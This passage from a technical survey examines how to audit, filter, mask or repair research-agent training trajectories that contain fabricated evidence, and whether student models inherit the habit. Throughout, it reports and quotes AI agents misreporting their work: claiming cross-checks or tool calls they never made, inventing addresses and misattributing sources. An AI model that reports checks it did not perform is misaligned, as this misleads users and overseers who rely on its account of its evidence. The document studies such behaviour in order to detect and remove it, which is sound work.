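An easier test is to check whether the teacher ever reached a page known to support the answer. Before collecting trajectories, Li and colleagues searched the web for each question together with its reference answer, and added about 10,000 of the resulting "gold" documents to their collection. In an experiment with four attempts per question, the teacher was correct 56.86% of the time, but the hit rate for gold documents was 29.54%. If the hit rate is the share of attempts that reached at least one gold document, then at least 48% of the correct attempts never reached one. Without the gold documents in the collection, the teacher was still correct 43.81% of the time, with a hit rate of 1.73%.

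Some of those answers probably came from memory, but the data can't show how many. There were fewer than two gold documents per question, and any of the other 15 million documents might also have contained the answer.

In BrowseComp-Plus, where people verified the supporting documents, 95.01% of correct runs opened a gold page and about 5% did not. Of the 303 runs that opened no gold page, 7.9% (about 24) were correct. The gap between this 5% and the earlier 48% may come more from how completely each set lists its supporting pages than from the agents. Even a complete list would only help check the final answer, since a teacher can open the right page and then invent a second source. The test is still a good way to decide which correct trajectories to read first.

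### Rates from research agents

Zhan and colleagues checked claims that six agents made at all stages of their research, including the final report. Their "fabricated" category includes any claim that the recorded evidence does not support.

| Agent | Claims fabricated | Claims misattributed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| OpenAI | 14.6% | 7.5% |
| Perplexity | 9.8% | 12.2% |
| Qwen | 11.5% | 11.4% |
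| Grok | 15.1% | 12.6% |
| Salesforce | 10.6% | 21.4% |

These rates are probably higher than a builder would find in a teacher's correct trajectories. The researchers ran two other agents on 322 candidate questions, kept the 75 that produced the worst errors, and added 25 questions that have no answer. Half of the final 100 questions are open-ended, so a builder could not filter those trajectories for correct answers. On the other 50, the agents were right only 6% to 40% of the time. For most agents, a fabricated claim in an intermediate summary often came before a wrong answer, so trajectories that end correctly may contain fewer such claims.

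The judge's leniency lowers the rates, but the way the researchers obtained the commercial agents' trajectories raises them. They had to reconstruct these trajectories from what the agents' websites displayed, so a claim based on a page that the agent read but the website did not show would look fabricated.

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* gives rates for cited addresses. It classed 10.7% of the addresses from two research agents as invented, compared with 4.8% for eight models that answer with the help of a web search. But the two agents were very different:

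| | Addresses checked | Addresses per question | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's research agent | 11,309 | 113.1 | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's research agent | 4,121 | 41.2 | 3.5% |

Google's agent supplied nearly three-quarters of the addresses, so it largely determines the combined figure. OpenAI's agent invented addresses less often than the eight simpler models did on average, so a builder can't assume that every research agent invents more addresses than a simpler system. Using simulated tools, Gurram found even more variation in how often models reported tool results without an executed call, from 0% to 42.5%.

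The address study had no retrieval logs, so its rates count only dead addresses with no copy in the Wayback Machine. They leave out live pages that an agent cited without retrieving. The models it tested, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, are several generations old.

### Correct answers about stored conversations

One study from another setting does report how often correct answers are fully supported. In *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested memory systems, which help a language model answer questions about long earlier conversations. They took 240 questions from LoCoMo, a benchmark built on ten such conversations, and had a judge compare every factual claim in each answer with the original text. If the judge found no evidence for a claim, a program searched the conversation again before the final verdict.

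| System | Claims per answer | Claims supported | Correct answers with every claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEMORI | 4.90 | 91.2% | 70.1% |
| MemR³ | 5.75 | 92.5% | 73.6% |
| QEMem | 2.73 | 89.6% | 80.4% |
| SimpleMem | 2.38 | 93.3% | 90.0% |

Between 10% and 30% of the correct answers contained at least one claim that the judge did not accept as supported. For QEMem, the researchers' own system, 73.2% of all answers were correct and fully supported, and another 17.9% were correct but not fully supported. Many of the unsupported claims were in explanations around the answer. When the researchers counted only the claims that made up the answer, the differences between the systems shrank and were no longer statistically significant.

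A browsing trajectory could easily contain more unsupported claims, because it makes far more claims than these short answers. The judge was also more lenient than a log check would be, because it compared claims with the whole conversation. A claim could pass even if the system had never retrieved the passage behind it. Claude Opus 4.5 both wrote and judged the answers, so it may have missed some of its own mistakes.

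### Converting between claims, citations and trajectories

MemR³'s claims were supported more often than QEMem's, yet fewer of its correct answers were fully supported. It made about twice as many claims per answer, so it had more chances to make a mistake. If each of $n$ claims is faulty with probability $p$, and the faults are independent, the chance that a trajectory contains at least one is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

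The same rate per claim can therefore mean very different things for short and long records. The last row below uses 286 claims, the average per trajectory among those that Zhan and colleagues' annotators examined.

| Claims per trajectory | 0.1% of claims faulty | 1% faulty | 10% faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% of trajectories | 4.9% | 41% |
| 40 | 3.9% | 33% | 99% |
| 286 | 25% | 94% | over 99.9% |

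For the four memory systems, this formula predicts the share of fully supported answers to within four percentage points. It probably works less well for long searches, where one false claim leads to others. Zhan and colleagues found such chains in their trajectories, and in those from Gemini and OpenAI, more than 57% of the errors that set off later ones occurred in the first third. When faults cluster like this, fewer trajectories are affected. A relation that holds without independence is

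$$\text{share of trajectories affected} = \frac{n \times p}{\text{average faults per affected trajectory}}$$

With 286 claims and a 1% fault rate, a trajectory has 2.86 faults on average. If each affected trajectory has ten faults, only 29% of trajectories are affected, instead of the 94% in the table. A builder who publishes a rate per claim should also publish the number of claims and how the faults are distributed across trajectories.

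Rates per citation use yet another denominator. In the lighthouse specimen, five of the seven claims (71%) are faulty. One of its four cited sources (25%) is invented, since it never appears in the log. This rate leaves out S4 and S5, the invented cross-check and the remembered birth year, because neither names a source. Counted by trajectory, the specimen is one faulty record out of one. OpenAI's research agent invented only 3.5% of its addresses, but it gave 41.2 addresses per question, so an average report contained 1.4 invented ones.

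Some published scores are not rates at all. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, gave nine agents evidence-grounding scores from 0.80 to 0.97. For each answer, a model estimates the probability that the cited evidence supports each claim, and the score is the geometric mean of those probabilities. They describe the score as very sensitive to a single unsupported claim, but this holds only for short answers. If 99 claims have a probability of 1 and the last has 0.01, the score is still

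$$(1^{99} \times 0.01)^{1/100} \approx 0.955$$

An agent with a score of 0.95 could therefore have a clearly unsupported claim in every long answer.

### Auditing a training set

Since published rates are a poor guide, builders need to measure their own data. They first decide what to count, such as the share of correct-answer trajectories with at least one piece of fabricated evidence. Misattributions and other unsupported claims should have separate totals. Builders should sample from trajectories that passed the correct-answer filter. A smaller sample of wrong-answer trajectories is also worth labelling, because comparing the two shows whether the filter removes faulty records.

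**Choosing the sample.** A simple random sample of correct trajectories would contain few from hard questions. The teacher attempted each *OpenResearcher* question 16 times, solving about 30% of the questions nearly every time and over 20% almost never. A question it always solved could contribute 16 correct trajectories, while one it solved once contributed only one. Yet lucky guesses are most likely on hard questions, where *Iris* also warns that correct trajectories can contain bad steps, such as a call to a nonexistent tool.

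Length matters too, because a longer trajectory has more claims. Half of the successful *OpenResearcher* trajectories used 24 tool calls or fewer, but the longest used 172. A builder can group trajectories by length and by the share of attempts that succeeded, then sample from each group. Grouping by topic may also be worthwhile if the set covers many fields. In the address study, between 4.0% (mathematics) and 17.4% (healthcare) of Claude Sonnet 4.5's addresses failed to load.

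**Correcting for the checker's errors.** An automatic checker can cover the whole set, but the share it flags is not the share that is faulty. Suppose it catches a share $s$ of faulty items and wrongly flags a share $f$ of sound ones. If it flags a share $q$ overall, the true share is

$$\pi = \frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

The result can depend heavily on $s$ and $f$. The precision, recall and accuracy that Zhan and colleagues report for their checker imply that $s$ is about 95% and $f$ about 5% on FEVER, the Wikipedia benchmark, and about 87% and 13% on SciFact-Open, the scientific benchmark. If a checker flags 22% of claims, the FEVER values give a true rate of 19% and the SciFact-Open values give 12%. Nobody has measured the checker's errors on real research trajectories, so neither figure is a corrected result for the six agents. Builders should therefore measure $s$ and $f$ on their own data.

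It is simpler to label some flagged and some unflagged trajectories from every group by hand, which corrects for both kinds of error directly:

$$\hat{\pi} = \sum_c W_c\, r_c$$

Each cell $c$ contains either the flagged or the unflagged trajectories from one group. $W_c$ is the cell's share of the whole set, which the builder knows exactly, and $r_c$ is the share of the cell's labelled trajectories found to be faulty.

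The figures below are invented. A set has 50,000 correct trajectories, and people label 25 flagged and 25 unflagged trajectories from each of four groups.

| Group | Flagged | Faulty, of 25 flagged | Unflagged | Faulty, of 25 unflagged | Estimated faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, short | 2,000 | 15 | 18,000 | 2 | 2,640 |
| Easy, long | 3,000 | 18 | 9,000 | 4 | 3,600 |
| Hard, short | 2,400 | 20 | 5,600 | 5 | 3,040 |
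| Hard, long | 5,000 | 21 | 5,000 | 8 | 5,800 |
| Total | 12,400 | | 37,600 | | 15,080 |

In the first row, 15 out of 25 is 60%, which gives 1,200 of the 2,000 trajectories, and 2 out of 25 is 8%, which gives 1,440 of the 18,000. The checker flagged 24.8% of the whole set, but the corrected estimate is 30.2%. A single overall figure would not show that the rate rises from 13% among short trajectories on easy questions to 58% among long ones on hard questions.

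This method needs a checker that leaves a reasonable number of long trajectories unflagged. The checker could flag a trajectory only if it contains an address or quotation missing from the log, or a claim that two judges agree is unsupported.

People labelling trajectories by hand should judge each claim before they see the checker's verdict. At the 10 to 20 seconds per item that Zhan and colleagues report, reading a trajectory with 286 claims takes about 50 to 95 minutes, so 200 trajectories of that size would take roughly 160 to 320 hours. If the builder only wants the share of trajectories affected, a labeller can stop at the first definite fault. Two people should label some of the same trajectories to show how much the result depends on the labeller.

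**Reporting an interval.** With $n_c$ labelled trajectories in each cell, the standard error is

$$SE = \sqrt{\sum_c W_c^2\,\frac{r_c(1-r_c)}{n_c}}$$

In the example, the standard error is 2.9 percentage points. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% interval from 24.5% to 35.8%. Almost half of the variance comes from one cell, the 18,000 unflagged short trajectories on easy questions, because only 25 labels represent more than a third of the set. Labelling 100 of those trajectories instead of 25 would reduce the margin of error from 5.7 points to about 4.6.

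The formula is unreliable when a cell has very few faults. If none of a cell's 25 labelled trajectories is faulty, the formula treats that cell's rate as exactly zero, although a true rate as high as 11% would produce that result one time in twenty. A better method in such cases is to draw many plausible rates for each cell from a beta distribution based on its counts, and take the middle 95% of the resulting totals. Attempts at the same question may also share a fault, so the sample should include only one trajectory per question where possible.

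The interval accounts only for sampling error, not for labelling mistakes or gaps in the log. If missing tool outputs leave some trajectories undecidable, the builder can calculate the estimate twice, counting them all first as sound and then as faulty. In the example, if the undecidable trajectories made up 4% of the set and the 30.2% did not include them, the estimate would range from 30.2% to 34.2% before sampling error.

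## Removing, masking or repairing flawed training examples

When an audit finds false statements about the evidence in a trajectory, the builder can drop the trajectory, keep it but exclude the false statements from the loss (masking), rewrite the statements, or have the teacher model try the question again. The choice depends mainly on how much of the trajectory relies on the false statements.

### The four remedies

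| Remedy | Main cost | When it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the trajectory | Loses the sound steps too, and changes the mix of questions | The teacher has other clean attempts at the question |
| Mask the false statements | Needs their exact positions, and the student still reads them | Nothing later relies on them |
| Rewrite them | Needs an edit and a second check | Wrong citations, altered quotations, and claims the trajectory can do without |
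| Sample again | A new search, in whole or in part | Hard questions with few correct attempts, and checks the teacher could really have made |

An example run in *OffSeeker* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a paper on building small research agents, shows how these remedies differ. The agent must work out how many cups of honey to remove from a gallon before it weighs less than a gallon of mayonnaise, using densities from certain chemistry materials on the LibreTexts website. It finds both densities on a textbook page on another site, Pressbooks, but writes that it found them in the specified LibreTexts materials. It then runs a calculation, repeats the claim, and answers six. The printed tool outputs are abridged, but none connects the Pressbooks page with LibreTexts. *OffSeeker* presents this run to show how the agent works, not as a record that passed its training filters.

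Dropping the run is the safest remedy. It is also the simplest, because the builder only has to judge the trajectory as a whole. This discards a sound search and calculation, but that hardly matters if the teacher has produced other clean attempts.

Masking keeps those steps, but the builder has to find both copies of the claim. If the builder masks only the first copy, the second is still a training target, and the student can easily predict it by copying the first.

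A rewrite could attribute the densities to a Pressbooks textbook and add that the agent has not confirmed the edition. That would be true, but the next recorded step would still be the calculation, even though the search results had listed LibreTexts pages on density that the agent could have checked. The student would learn to acknowledge a gap in its evidence and continue without trying to fill it. Rewriting works better when no later step depends on the fault. In the lighthouse specimen, a program can restore the word "delay" in S3 and change page A to page B in S6. It can also delete the invented notice, the invented cross-check and the remembered birth year without affecting the rest. Edited trajectories should go through the log check again, because an edit can introduce a new error.

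Sampling again can supply the missing evidence. The builder can cut the honey run just before the false claim and let the teacher continue from there, perhaps by visiting LibreTexts. This reuses the earlier tool calls, whereas starting over repeats the whole search. Starting over has a reasonable chance of producing a clean run if the fault was occasional, as it usually was in Bronder's artificial tables.

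Builders can also correct a step before it runs. In *Harness-Zero*, Ye, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a reviewing agent read each response the student proposed and either pass it or replace it with the smallest coherent correction. For example, if the student announced too early that a task was finished, the reviewer could replace the announcement with code that checked the work. The harness then ran the code, so the trajectory contained a real check and its result. The reviewer could not see hidden solutions or any part of the environment that the student had not seen. The researchers masked any reviewer comments that slipped into a replacement.

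The tasks involved spreadsheets, simulated apps and chemistry. In a controlled comparison, a model trained on the reviewed trajectories succeeded 30% of the time. Models trained on data from other sources, including trajectories taken directly from a stronger model, succeeded 3% to 15% of the time. These figures don't show whether the trained model reported its checks honestly. The method would still suit a teacher model for research tasks that tends to claim searches it never ran, though it requires reviewing every step, including the sound ones.

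### How step masking works

Masking changes the ordinary training loss by adding a weight $w_i$ for each token:

$$L_w(\theta) = -\frac{\sum_i m_i w_i \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})}{\sum_i m_i w_i}$$

As before, $m_i$ is 1 for the teacher's tokens and 0 for tool outputs. The builder sets $w_i = 0$ for the tokens of a flagged statement and $w_i = 1$ elsewhere. Training then makes the flagged statement neither more nor less likely, so a student that already tends to write such statements still tends to write them after training.

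Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) tested masking on software repair in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*. They took 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed trajectories and had Claude 4 Sonnet label each step as good, unnecessary or harmful. They then masked the harmful steps and trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on the masked trajectories. They evaluated the model on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems where a repair counts as successful if it passes the project's tests.

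| Training data | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| All 10,000 trajectories, no masking | 28.5% |
| The 5,000 successful trajectories only | 30.9% |
| All 10,000, with harmful steps masked in the failed ones | 32.2% |
| All 10,000, with harmful steps masked in all of them | 29.4% |

Dropping the failures raised the score by 2.4 points over training on everything, and masking their harmful steps raised it by 3.7. The 1.3-point difference between the two methods (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 2.3) is small, since two models trained the same way from different random seeds differed by 1.1 points on average. Models trained with either method solved 45.8% of the problems at least once in seven attempts.

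The last row is the most relevant to browsing records, because flawed records that pass a correct-answer filter are successful trajectories. Masking steps in successful trajectories lowered the score from 32.2% to 29.4%, possibly because the labels were poor. On 444 steps that people had labelled by hand, the labelling model found only 28% of the harmful ones, and about 40% of the steps it called harmful were not. Its instructions also told it to compare each step with the shortest correct solution it could imagine, which may have led it to label useful detours as harmful. Checking a log for an invented address is much more reliable, so the result is evidence only against masking based on loose judgements. The labels cost $660 for 5,000 trajectories, or about 13 cents each.

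A masked statement stays in $x_{<i}$, the text the student uses to predict each later token. This can be useful in software repair, where a bad edit often leads to an error message or a failed test, and the agent then fixes the edit. Masking the edit while training on the repair was meant to teach recovery without teaching the mistake.

In web research, tool results rarely expose a false claim about evidence. A teacher model that writes "I cross-checked this in two other sources" without having done so gets no error, and may continue, "With three sources in agreement, the answer is 1907." If the builder masks only the first sentence, the student still trains on the second and learns to treat a claimed check as a real one. Checking the text against the browsing log would flag both sentences, but not a decision based on the false claim, such as ending the search early. If the teacher stopped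 searching because of a cross-check it never did, the builder should drop the trajectory or resume it from that point.

In the lighthouse specimen, step 5 contains all seven statements and the answer. Masking the whole step would remove the two sound statements and the answer from the loss, so the builder should mask individual sentences instead.

Builders can also choose which steps to train on instead of which to exclude. *AREX* does this in a later stage of training. It applies the loss only to key steps, such as the tool call that finally brings relevant evidence or the moment when the agent abandons a wrong hypothesis. Everything earlier stays visible to the model but is masked from the loss. A claim of progress does not qualify as a key step without evidence from a valid tool output. However, this stage follows ordinary training on whole trajectories, so the model has already been trained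 to produce any false statement that got past the filters.

### What published recipes check

Most published recipes that look for unsupported claims drop the whole trajectory when they find one. *WebWatcher* (Geng, Xia and colleagues, 2025), a recipe for agents that work with images as well as text, uses GPT-4o to review each step of the trajectories with correct answers. The recipe discards any trajectory with hallucinated content, contradictions or unjustified tool calls, partly to exclude lucky guesses. GPT-4o also wrote the trajectories, so it may overlook some of its own typical mistakes.

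Zhou and colleagues run five checks in order and discard a trajectory at the first failure:

1. No tool result is empty or contains an error message.
2. Every message has the required format.
3. The trajectory has between 8,192 and 131,072 tokens.
4. The final answer is correct.
5. A judge finds none of six faults, which include falsely claimed tool use and fabricated search results.

This order saves money because only trajectories that pass the earlier checks reach the last judge. But the first check also deletes every trajectory in which a tool failed and the teacher reported the failure. The student needs these examples because a failed call creates a risk that it will invent a result. A builder could keep these trajectories and check what the teacher wrote after the failure.

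*AREX* removes trajectories with unsupported claims or references, and those in which the teacher gives its answer a low confidence score. The confidence rule probably removes some guesses, but it also removes answers about which the teacher was rightly unsure, so the student sees few examples of justified uncertainty.

In *Open Data Synthesis for Deep Research*, Xia, Luo and colleagues (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to look for shortcuts in searching or reasoning. They deliberately kept trajectories with shortcuts among the 24,000 correct ones used for the first round of training, because they reasoned that a small model benefits early on from seeing varied strategies. For the second round, the newly trained model produced 16,494 trajectories, and the Gemini filter kept 3,450. The filter also favoured searches with several turns and a finer breakdown of the task, so the 79% it removed is not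 a rate of fabrication.

In *PrimeSeeker* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a program highlighted useful passages in the tool outputs while the teacher searched, except those that contained the answer. The highlights raised the teacher's accuracy by 2 to 7 percentage points, so they could also help when a builder resamples hard questions. The researchers removed the highlights before training the student. Because the teacher might have relied on them, a verifier then discarded trajectories whose reasoning or tool calls the student could not justify from the question and the unmarked history.

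The same project has a coverage audit, which checks whether a trajectory contains the evidence that a successful search should find. Peng and colleagues use it to set rewards in reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, not to filter the teacher's records. It would be a poor filter for fabricated evidence. The lighthouse specimen would pass because it contains all the evidence it needs, on pages A and B, even though it also contains five false or unsupported statements.

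Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply stricter rules to a simpler kind of example in *Verifiable Memory*. Their teacher writes single commands for managing an agent's memory, such as adding or retrieving an entry. Seven checks require that

- the output contains exactly one command;
- the current task permits that command;
- all its arguments are present;
- every entry it refers to exists;
- all those entries belong to the same question;
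- the command has a valid effect on the memory;
- nothing in it reveals the answer, uses future information or lacks support.

Failed commands are discarded without repair. The checks on references would carry over to browsing records in which the teacher cites pages by ID.

| Recipe | Checks beyond the final answer | Removal figures given with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Geng and colleagues | GPT-4o reviews each step; at least three tool calls | None |
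| *AREX* | Unsupported claims and references, invalid tool use, low confidence | None |
| Zhou and colleagues | Tool errors, format, length, then a judge for six faults | Final size only, 33,000 |
| Xia and colleagues | Gemini looks for shortcuts | 16,494 cut to 3,450 |
| Peng and colleagues | A verifier looks for support in the visible history | Final size only, 9,221 |
| Sun and colleagues | Seven checks on single memory commands | Final size only, 32,000 |

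Zhou, Xia, Peng and their colleagues do not compare a student model trained on filtered records with one trained on the same records without filtering, so their benchmark scores can't show how much the filters contributed.

### The objection that filtering hardly matters

Li and colleagues tested the correct-answer filter directly in the *OpenResearcher* project. They trained three student models the same way on different selections of the teacher's trajectories, then measured their accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus.

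| Trajectories used for training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 54.81% |
| Wrong answers only | 55.06% |
| Both | 54.46% |

All three selections raised the model's score from 20.8% to about 55%. With 830 questions, a score near 55% has a standard error of about 1.7 points, much larger than any difference in the table, and Li and colleagues decline to rank the selections. They explain the similar gains by arguing that a student model can still learn from a failed search how to order its tool calls, inspect evidence and decide when to stop.

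Slinko and colleagues found the opposite on software tasks, where adding unmasked failed trajectories lowered the score. This may be because training on a wrong edit does more harm than training on a search that finds nothing useful.

Another experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that the evidence in a trajectory matters more than the answer. They removed the gold documents, which support the answers, from the teacher's collection. The teacher still solved many of the questions, but a student trained on the new trajectories scored only 6.35% on BrowseComp-Plus. The teacher made four attempts per question instead of sixteen, so part of the drop may be due to having less data. Searching a collection with so little relevant evidence also changes how the teacher searches. The researchers did not count unsupported claims in this experiment.

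All of these experiments measure task success. BrowseComp-Plus scores the final answer, and SWE-bench Verified runs tests on the repaired code. A student model that gives the right year but claims a cross-check it never made still receives full credit. The three nearly equal scores therefore do not show whether the students reported their evidence equally accurately.

If wrong-answer trajectories are just as useful for training, filtering for support may be easier, because a builder can replace correct trajectories that contain fabricated evidence with well-supported ones that end in the wrong answer. The builder should mask the wrong answer and any false conclusion that leads to it.

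### What an imperfect checker leaves behind

Suppose 15% of 10,000 trajectories are flawed. A checker flags 74% of the flawed ones (its recall) and passes 90% of the sound ones (its specificity). The builder drops every trajectory the checker flags.

| | Flawed | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before checking | 1,500 | 8,500 | 10,000 |
| Dropped | 1,110 | 850 | 1,960 |
| Kept | 390 | 7,650 | 8,040 |

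About 4.9% of the remaining trajectories are flawed, down from 15%. The price is 850 sound trajectories, or 43% of everything dropped. In general, if a share $\pi$ is flawed at the start, and the checker catches a share $s$ of flawed trajectories and wrongly flags a share $f$ of sound ones, the flawed share afterwards is

$$\pi' = \frac{\pi(1-s)}{\pi(1-s) + (1-\pi)(1-f)}$$

The recall of 0.74 comes from T-Tech's judge of customer-support answers. The specificity of 0.90 is a generous assumption, since that judge passed only about 66% of the answers in which reviewers found no errors. At a specificity of 0.66, the builder would discard about 2,900 sound trajectories, and 6.5% of the trajectories kept would be flawed.

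Adding a second checker of the same quality, and dropping a trajectory if either one flags it, would reduce the flawed share to about 1.5% but raise the number of sound trajectories lost from 850 to 1,615. These figures assume that the two checkers make unrelated mistakes. Real checkers would probably make some of the same mistakes, and so miss more flawed trajectories.

If the builder masks flagged sentences instead of dropping whole trajectories, each of the 850 false alarms excludes only a sentence or two from training. The 390 missed trajectories stay in the training data either way.

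Sampling new trajectories can restore the set to its original size. If 56.7% of new attempts are correct, as in *OpenResearcher*, and the correct ones are flawed at the same 15% rate, about 46% of attempts will pass both the answer filter and the checker. Replacing 1,960 trajectories then takes about 4,300 attempts, or roughly 144,000 searches at the *OpenResearcher* average of 33.6 per attempt. Those searches would cost about $144 at the lower of the two commercial prices that Li and colleagues quote. Running the teacher costs extra, and the flagged questions may be harder than average, which would increase the number of attempts needed.

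The builder should limit the number of retries. Suppose the teacher fabricates evidence every time it answers a certain question correctly. The checker misses 26% of flawed trajectories, so if its misses are independent, at least one of four such attempts will get through with a probability of

$$1 - 0.74^4 \approx 0.70$$

Sampling attempts at a question until one passes the checker favours faults that the checker can't detect. After a few failures, it is better to leave the question out or have a person read the attempts.

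### The tilt towards short, easy questions

Filtering for correct answers already favours short searches. In *OpenResearcher*, successful trajectories averaged 38.4 tool calls and failed ones 71.7. Checking claims adds to this bias, because longer trajectories contain more claims and so are flagged more often.

The invented audit of 50,000 trajectories, with an estimated 30.2% faulty, shows the combined effect. If the builder drops every flagged trajectory, 37,600 remain:

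| Group | Share of the set before | Share after | Still faulty after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, short | 40.0% | 47.9% | 8% |
| Easy, long | 24.0% | 23.9% | 16% |
| Hard, short | 16.0% | 14.9% | 20% |
| Hard, long | 20.0% | 13.3% | 32% |

The overall share of faulty trajectories falls by half, to 14.9%. But half of the long trajectories on hard questions are also lost, and almost a third of those left are faulty. The student model gets fewer examples of the searches it most needs to learn, and those examples are the least reliable.

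Minimum-length rules, such as the 8,192 tokens in *OffSeeker* or the three tool calls in *WebWatcher*, remove short trajectories, including those in which the teacher quickly found good evidence, but do not add any on hard questions.

Treating easy and hard questions differently is more useful. For easy questions, the builder can drop every flagged trajectory and limit the number of trajectories per question. For hard questions, where correct attempts are scarce, people can review the flagged trajectories, mask or rewrite isolated faults, and sample again where a fault affects the search. Well-supported attempts that end in a wrong answer come mostly from hard questions, so they can fill some of the remaining gaps.

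## Testing what the student model inherits

Developers drop, mask or repair flawed trajectories because they expect a student model trained on them to make similar false statements. Nobody appears to have tested this directly on browsing records. The closest controlled evidence comes from a study of a customer-support agent, and studies of mathematics, search and coding each cover part of the question.

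### How the habit could pass to the student

The student learns to predict the teacher's words from the trajectory alone, but the teacher also draws on knowledge from its own training, which the trajectory doesn't contain. Suppose the teacher writes "I also found that Renwick was born in 1858" when no tool output gives a birth year. The student can lower its loss by memorising that year, which helps only with questions about Renwick. It can also lower its loss by learning to state a birth year at this point, whether or not a page has supplied one, and that habit carries over to new questions.

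Let $c$ be the visible text and $z$ the teacher's private knowledge. The student that minimises the loss predicts

$$p_\theta(x \mid c) = \sum_z P(z \mid c)\, p_T(x \mid c, z)$$

This is the teacher's average behaviour over all the cases that look the same to the student. The student can copy how often the teacher states a fact, but it doesn't have the information the teacher based that statement on.

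Suppose no page gives a birth year in any of 1,000 searches. The teacher states one anyway in 200 of them and is right 95% of the time, so it makes 10 false statements. A student that states a year just as often but knows the right one only 40% of the time makes 120 false statements. If either model claims a cross-check it never made, that claim is false regardless of what the model knows.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Search, Do not Guess*, measured this difference in knowledge on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. They trained a small classifier to estimate, from a model's internal states, whether the model could answer a search query from memory. They then made each model answer from memory, instead of searching, for the 10% of queries where confidence was highest. This lowered accuracy by 0.6 points for the large model, Qwen3-32B, and by 15.0 points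 for a student with 1.7 billion parameters.

Knowing a fact can also make a search for it look unnecessary. In *Same Trajectory, Different Knowledge*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2026) had a model score the same search query with and without the needed fact in its context. Among 396 searches whose results had improved the final answer, adding the fact lowered the score in 251 (63.4%). The experiment concerned on-policy distillation, in which a teacher scores the student's own attempts instead of writing examples for it. The scoring model was the same size in both conditions, so the result isolates the effect of having the fact. It doesn't show how often a strong teacher skips searches in its own trajectories.

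*The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) similarly argues that on-policy distillation trains the student to be overconfident when the teacher has information that the student lacks. It proposes a target confidence based on the share of the student's own attempts that succeed. For browsing records, this suggests that the student's knowledge, not the teacher's, should determine when an answer from memory is acceptable.

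### A controlled test in mathematics

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether a student model picks up a fault that the correct-answer filter can't detect, in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*. They had Qwen3-8B solve 935 mathematics problems under two prompts. One gave only the problem, and the other added the answer and asked for reasoning that reached it. They kept the correct solutions from each prompt, trained a separate copy of Qwen3-8B on each set with the same settings, and tested both copies without showing them any answers.

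| | Trained without the answer in view | Trained with the answer in view |
|---|---|---|
| Answer appears in the first fifth of the reasoning, training data | 26.6% | 47.4% |
| Answer appears in the first fifth of the reasoning, student's own solutions | 36.5% | 48.7% |
| Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems | 95.1% | 78.9% |

The untrained model put the answer in the first fifth 38.7% of the time. The student trained on examples from a model that could see the answer therefore learned to state answers early, even though it couldn't see them. On the 387 problems that both students and the untrained model solved, the students still differed by 9.4 percentage points.

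Most of the loss of accuracy came from the instruction to reason towards the answer. When the researchers tried two neutral instructions instead and left the answer in the prompt, the loss fell from 16.2 points to 1.3 and 0.7. Length doesn't explain the loss, because a student trained on ordinary solutions shortened to match the others still scored 95.0%.

The experiment shows that students can inherit a habit from correct examples, but the habit was stating an answer early, not inventing evidence. The teacher and student were also the same model, so they did not differ in knowledge. The researchers found no loss on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and science. Research questions depend on both knowledge and reasoning, so the size of the effect on a research agent is hard to predict.

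### The customer-support experiment

*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* tests this more directly by comparing student models trained with and without a filter for unsupported statements. T-Tech's agent answers questions from a bank's customers about referral bonuses. It can look up customer records and search a knowledge base of 12 files, then answer, ask a question, transfer the customer to a person, or exit to general support.

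The teacher was GPT-5.5, which critiqued its own drafts before each text answer. The student was Qwen3.6-27B. A GPT-5.5 judge then compared the answer with the tool outputs and company rules, and T-Tech dropped any trajectory the judge flagged. T-Tech kept trajectories without a text answer. The filtered set contained 8,178 trajectories.

T-Tech tested the models on the same 500 conversations and used the same judge to calculate a "hallucination rate", the share of text answers that the judge flagged. The last two columns below show results per 100 conversations, calculated by multiplying the published rates.

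| Model | Text answers flagged | Conversations given a text answer | Flagged answers per 100 conversations | Unflagged answers per 100 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3.6-27B | 68.6% | 72.3% | 49.6 | 22.7 |
| GPT-5.5 teacher with self-critique | 15.8% | 70.9% | 11.2 | 59.7 |
| Student, unfiltered data | 19.5% | 70.5% | 13.7 | 56.8 |
| Student, half the unfiltered data | 27.4% | 51.9% | 14.2 | 37.7 |
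| Student, filtered data | 13.6% | 60.2% | 8.2 | 52.0 |

Even unfiltered imitation cut the rate from 68.6% to 19.5%, so training on flawed records can still be much better than no training. The unfiltered student had a higher rate than its teacher, which fits the proposed mechanism, but a smaller model might make more mistakes for other reasons.

Filtering lowered the student's rate to 13.6%, slightly below the teacher's. The smaller training set doesn't explain this drop, because halving the unfiltered data raised the rate to 27.4%.

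Part of the gain may come from answering less often. The filtered student gave 10.3 fewer text answers per 100 conversations. If it had dropped those answers at random, flagged answers would have fallen by about 2.0 per 100, but they fell by 5.6. The student must have either made fewer errors or avoided conversations where it was likely to make them, and the totals don't show which. Exits rose from 15.2% to 22.9% of conversations, probably in part because the filter removed flagged answers and kept exits. A separate judge found that the share of responses addressing the customer's need rose slightly, from 78.3% to 80.4%, so the extra exits don't seem to have been mostly mistakes.

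T-Tech doesn't give a confidence interval for the filter's effect. If we treat the two students' answers as independent samples from a single run, the standard error is about 2.9 points, so the 5.9-point improvement is about two standard errors. The published rates average three runs, which should reduce the noise somewhat, but they don't measure how much the result would change if the students were retrained.

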